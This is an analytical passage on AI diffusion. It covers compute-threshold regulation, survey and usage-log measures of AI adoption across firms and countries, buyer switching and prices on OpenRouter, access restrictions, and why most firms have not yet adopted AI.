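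In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue for rules for developers of the most capable models. They propose safety standards, a duty to register and report on development, and powers to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. Such rules have the advantage of covering few companies, whose training runs are large enough to be easy to find. But the authors also list rapid proliferation among the main difficulties, because it lets people get around the safeguards.

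Kembery doubts that such rules will keep working as small and open-weight models improve. Many use training compute to decide which models to cover, and the EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about a third of that next year and a hundredth in just over four years. A fixed threshold would soon miss equally capable new models. Cutting it to a third each year would keep covering them, but would also bring in more and more small developers. Kembery notes that nobody has worked out what evidence or procedure should guide such changes.

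A fixed threshold can still catch new dangers where they first appear, which is the purpose Pilz and colleagues have in mind. They expect oversight of the largest investors to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Older dangers need other measures once they fall below the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest much more monitoring, or regulating data, algorithms and new research. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on their work, adds that rules can focus on large companies until those companies face sharply diminishing returns.

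How long such controls work also depends on the type of harm. Some harms, such as a model guiding a novice through making a weapon, require only that the model pass a threshold of ability, which developers with small budgets will eventually reach too. Restricting a rival country's access to chips would only delay that country in reaching the threshold. Restrictions could have a lasting effect if the danger depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or how quickly, because developers with more computation may keep their advantage.

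Fogelson and colleagues point out that wide access could be good or bad for safety even if everyone's models become equally capable. Every additional developer adds risk if a single badly behaved model could cause a catastrophe, but having many well-behaved models may make everyone safer if they can protect people from the badly behaved ones.

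## Who uses the systems and who is kept out

Lags and catch-up formulas estimate when someone could have a capability, not how many people use it. A model can be on sale everywhere, or free to download, and still have few users. A very popular product can also run on a model well behind the frontier.

### Counting users

Suppose a company of ten people has one employee who asks ChatGPT a question every week and another whose AI agents write software all day. A survey of firms would count one company that uses AI, and a survey of workers would find that 20% use it. OpenAI would count up to two weekly users, while nearly all the tokens in a usage log would come from the second employee's agents. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that such differences between datasets can lead researchers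 to different conclusions.

Each source can also be incomplete or wrong. Managers may not know what their staff use, and workers may not know that a program contains a language model. A developer's user count covers only its own products and may count a person with two accounts twice. Usage logs record what people did rather than what they remember doing, but each log covers only one company's customers, who may not be typical.

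American figures from late 2025 show how far apart the results can be:

| Who answers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counted equally | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| Senior executives | AI anywhere in the firm | 78% |

The first two rows come from the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, as analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The third comes from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the last from the Atlanta Fed (2026).

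The 18% of firms that use AI employ 32% of workers, so they have, on average, about twice as many employees as firms that don't. Even if all their employees used AI, that would not account for the 41% of individuals who reported using it for work. The surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but many people probably use AI at firms that report not using it. The 78% is harder to explain. Executives who answer such surveys may work at larger firms, and may count occasional use by a single employee.

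### How a new question nearly doubled the answer

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Under the new question, the share was about 18% at first and reached 22% by July 2026.

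| Question | Period | Share of firms | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Sep 2023 to Nov 2025 | 3.7% to about 10% | 1.6x |
| New | Nov 2025 to Jul 2026 | About 18% to 22% | 1.35x |
| Both, joined | Sep 2023 to Jul 2026 | 3.7% to 22% | 1.9x |

The reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 18% when the wording of the survey question changed. Joining the two series makes the share appear to nearly double every year, which is faster than it grew under either question. The jump accounts for more than two-fifths of that apparent rise. Poleg, a writer who charts the survey, keeps the two series apart for this reason.

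It is hard to say whether adoption has slowed, because the new survey question covers more kinds of use than the old one, so comparisons between them aren't quite fair. Allen reports that the share grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, compared with a yearly rate of 35% under the new question, which suggests a slowdown. In percentage points, however, the share rose faster under the new question, by about 0.5 a month compared with 0.24 under the old one.

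### Users by company and by country

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, a 12-fold rise, or about 2.4x a year. Someone who sends one message a week counts the same as someone who works with the product all day, and the count doesn't show which model each person uses. It also leaves out people who use only a competitor's product and those who reach OpenAI's models through another company's software.

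Microsoft tries to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period. It starts with anonymous usage data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems (Microsoft, 2026). *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies. The table compares the Global North, meaning mostly rich countries, with the Global South. Its last row comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

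| Period | World | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In the second half of 2025, adoption rose by 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South, which Microsoft described as nearly twice as fast in the North. Relative to its starting share, adoption grew by about 8% in both. By this measure, it grew slightly faster in the South in the second quarter of 2026. The gap in percentage points keeps widening mainly because the North started with a higher share.

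These figures are reported to a tenth of a percentage point but are less certain than that. According to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), they come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot. They only partly cover use on Apple devices, and consolidated data are missing for Russia, Iran and China. China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so if its true rate were ten points above Microsoft's estimate of 16.4%, the world figure would rise by almost two points, about as much as it grew in the last two quarters of data.

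OpenAI's count also suggests that Microsoft's estimate is too low. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's 18.8% means roughly a billion people used any AI product over three months. Soon afterwards, OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion users in a single week. Some of those were duplicate accounts or people outside the age range, but the two figures can hardly both be accurate counts of people.

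Use varies widely between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, the rate was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation with GDP. But income doesn't explain all of the variation, since the United States, where many of the leading models come from, ranked 21st at 33.0%.

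Anthropic's Economic Index uses logs from Claude instead. For its January 2026 report, the company analysed a million conversations and a million requests from other software, all from one week in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) lists the United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea as the largest users. India ranks high mostly because of its large population. An earlier Anthropic report divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. By this measure, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

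Across countries, Anthropic found that 1% more GDP per person went with 0.7% more Claude use per person. A country with ten times the GDP per person would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7). *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) used the same data to show that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. A line through rich and poor countries can fit well overall even if income predicts little for the countries in between.

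Richer countries also tend to have better internet connections and more office work, so the correlation doesn't show that income itself matters. Microsoft attributes the divide to unequal access to electricity, the internet and basic digital skills. Language is another factor, because models have historically worked best in English. Digital Today reports that 12 of the 15 fastest-growing markets in early 2026 were in Asia, and that Microsoft attributes this partly to better performance in Asian languages. South Korea's rate rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in the following quarter. Microsoft also credits digital infrastructure, government strategies and consumers' enthusiasm, and its figures can't show how much of the growth is due to language.

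### Do buyers move to cheaper equivalents?

If a cheaper model matches an expensive one and nobody switches, the measured price falls but no customer pays less. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies what buyers do. It uses records from OpenRouter, the marketplace that also supplied Zhu's usage data, and data on firms' daily use of models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, up to June 2025.

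Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. But their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and was back at 25% by December. If buyers had cared only about scores and prices, closed models would have had almost no customers.

Buyers changed models often. The ten leading models in December accounted for about 60% of use on OpenRouter, and none of them had been on the market in February. But many customers moved to the next version from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later drew users from 3.7 in the same way and cost about the same, so customers who switched got a better model but not a lower price.

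On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others used a single model for over 90% of their tokens, so they were probably only trying out the other models.

Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, which makes it easier to see how buyers respond to price alone. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −1.11, meaning a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. That is a weak response when competitors sell the same model, though hosts differ in speed and reliability. The estimate reflects day-to-day changes, so it misses customers who take months to switch. It may also overstate how much customers care about price, because OpenRouter can choose the host for them.

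Average prices show the same pattern. The lowest price of a model at GPT-4's level fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid changed little during 2025. Input stayed near $1 per million tokens, and output varied between about $2 and $4. However, customers were using much better models by the end of the year, when the median token came from a model scoring 44 on a 100-point scale, up from 30 in January.

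In the study, each extra point went with a price about 4% higher, so this 14-point improvement would have multiplied the price by about 1.7 at the time. Getting it for the same money is roughly equivalent to a price fall of 42%, or 33% to 52% in other versions of the regression. The 42% fall is close to Zhu's 40% a year for the whole market and much smaller than the 13-fold yearly fall in the lowest cost of a fixed score.

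But Zhu also estimated a 22-fold fall for 56 models on OpenRouter, weighted by use. With a flat average price, a fall that large would require each extra point to be worth about 25% more, not 4%. The samples differ and nobody knows precisely what extra capability is worth to buyers, so the size of their gain is very uncertain. On OpenRouter, though, the gain came mainly from better models rather than cheaper tokens.

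Some customers choose cheap models when the task is easy. In late 2025, customers translating text paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while those working on search-engine optimisation paid $1.40. The models used for translation scored 32 on average, compared with 51 for those used for programming.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations for buyers' loyalty to closed models. The index may miss real differences in quality, or buyers may avoid open-weight models because of privacy, weaker support or an unfamiliar brand. Part of the measured saving doesn't exist if the first explanation is right, whereas under the second the saving is real but buyers don't take it. The low scores of open-weight models on CAISI's private tests support the first explanation, though they probably don't account for a 90% discount.

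The fixed cost of adopting AI is another reason not to seek the lowest token price. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions to automate. If a project costs $100,000 to set up and $10,000 a year in tokens, making tokens 13 times cheaper lowers the first year's bill by only 8%.

The evidence comes from OpenRouter, a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly young software companies, and Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that it handles just under 1% of all inference. Three of the study's four authors also work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to these models, though the results don't especially favor either company.

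### Barriers that a price list doesn't show

Some people can't buy the best models at any price. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to give subscribers and other customers access in the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers. Google likewise restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Most customers may wait only briefly for a model released in stages, but they may never get its restricted functions. A price index based on the public version would not capture either the delay or the restrictions.

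Governments can also cut off customers in other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce did this in June 2026 by requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic has released other advanced models since, but customers abroad now have to consider how long access will last as well as what it costs.

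No government can switch off an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, but the best ones are far too large for a home computer. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 44 top consumer graphics cards. Most users therefore have to rent it from a hosting company, which makes them dependent on a supplier again. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. They think other countries could realistically run models on hardware under their own control, but that very few could train frontier models.

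Users also need skills that a cheaper model doesn't provide. A Hindustan Times commentary cites a 2024 assessment of over 2.1 million Indian schoolchildren that found weak basic skills, especially in mathematics in the later grades. People who lack these skills will find it harder to notice when an AI answer is wrong. The commentary gives a plausible reason why access alone may bring little benefit, but it doesn't measure how much weak skills limit the use of AI in India.

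### Why most firms still don't use AI

In mid-2026, 22% of American firms were using AI. The share may be this low because organisations take years to adopt any new technology, as they have to choose software, train people and change how they work. It may also be that AI isn't yet useful enough for most of the firms that don't use it.

Firms' plans support the first reading. TechInformed (2026) describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were using it. This looks like a gradual rollout going to plan. Firms were too optimistic earlier. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%.

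Firms that have adopted AI could also use it much more, since 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions. In most industries, the applications that turn models into usable products are still at an early stage, according to the journal version of a study by Demirer and colleagues, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*. If so, many firms may be waiting for a product that fits their work rather than for a better or cheaper model.

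There is also good evidence that AI's usefulness is limited. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of the firms surveyed used AI, but that firms reported little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Many executives used it themselves, though only for a limited time on average. American executives told the Atlanta Fed that they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 2.25% over the next three years, or about 0.75% a year. That gain would be worthwhile, but modest for a technology said to do a large share of office work.

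The small effects so far could reflect either AI's limited usefulness or organisational delay. The share using AI is 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, about three times the average. This is some evidence that slow decisions aren't the main obstacle, since they might be expected to hold back large firms with many layers of management more than small ones. Large firms can spread the fixed costs over more work, and these industries do much of the writing, programming and analysis that models are best at. A small restaurant or building firm may have little such work, and most firms are small. Limited usefulness therefore probably explains much of the low overall share. Organisational delay is a more convincing explanation for why some large firms have adopted AI but use it in only a few functions.
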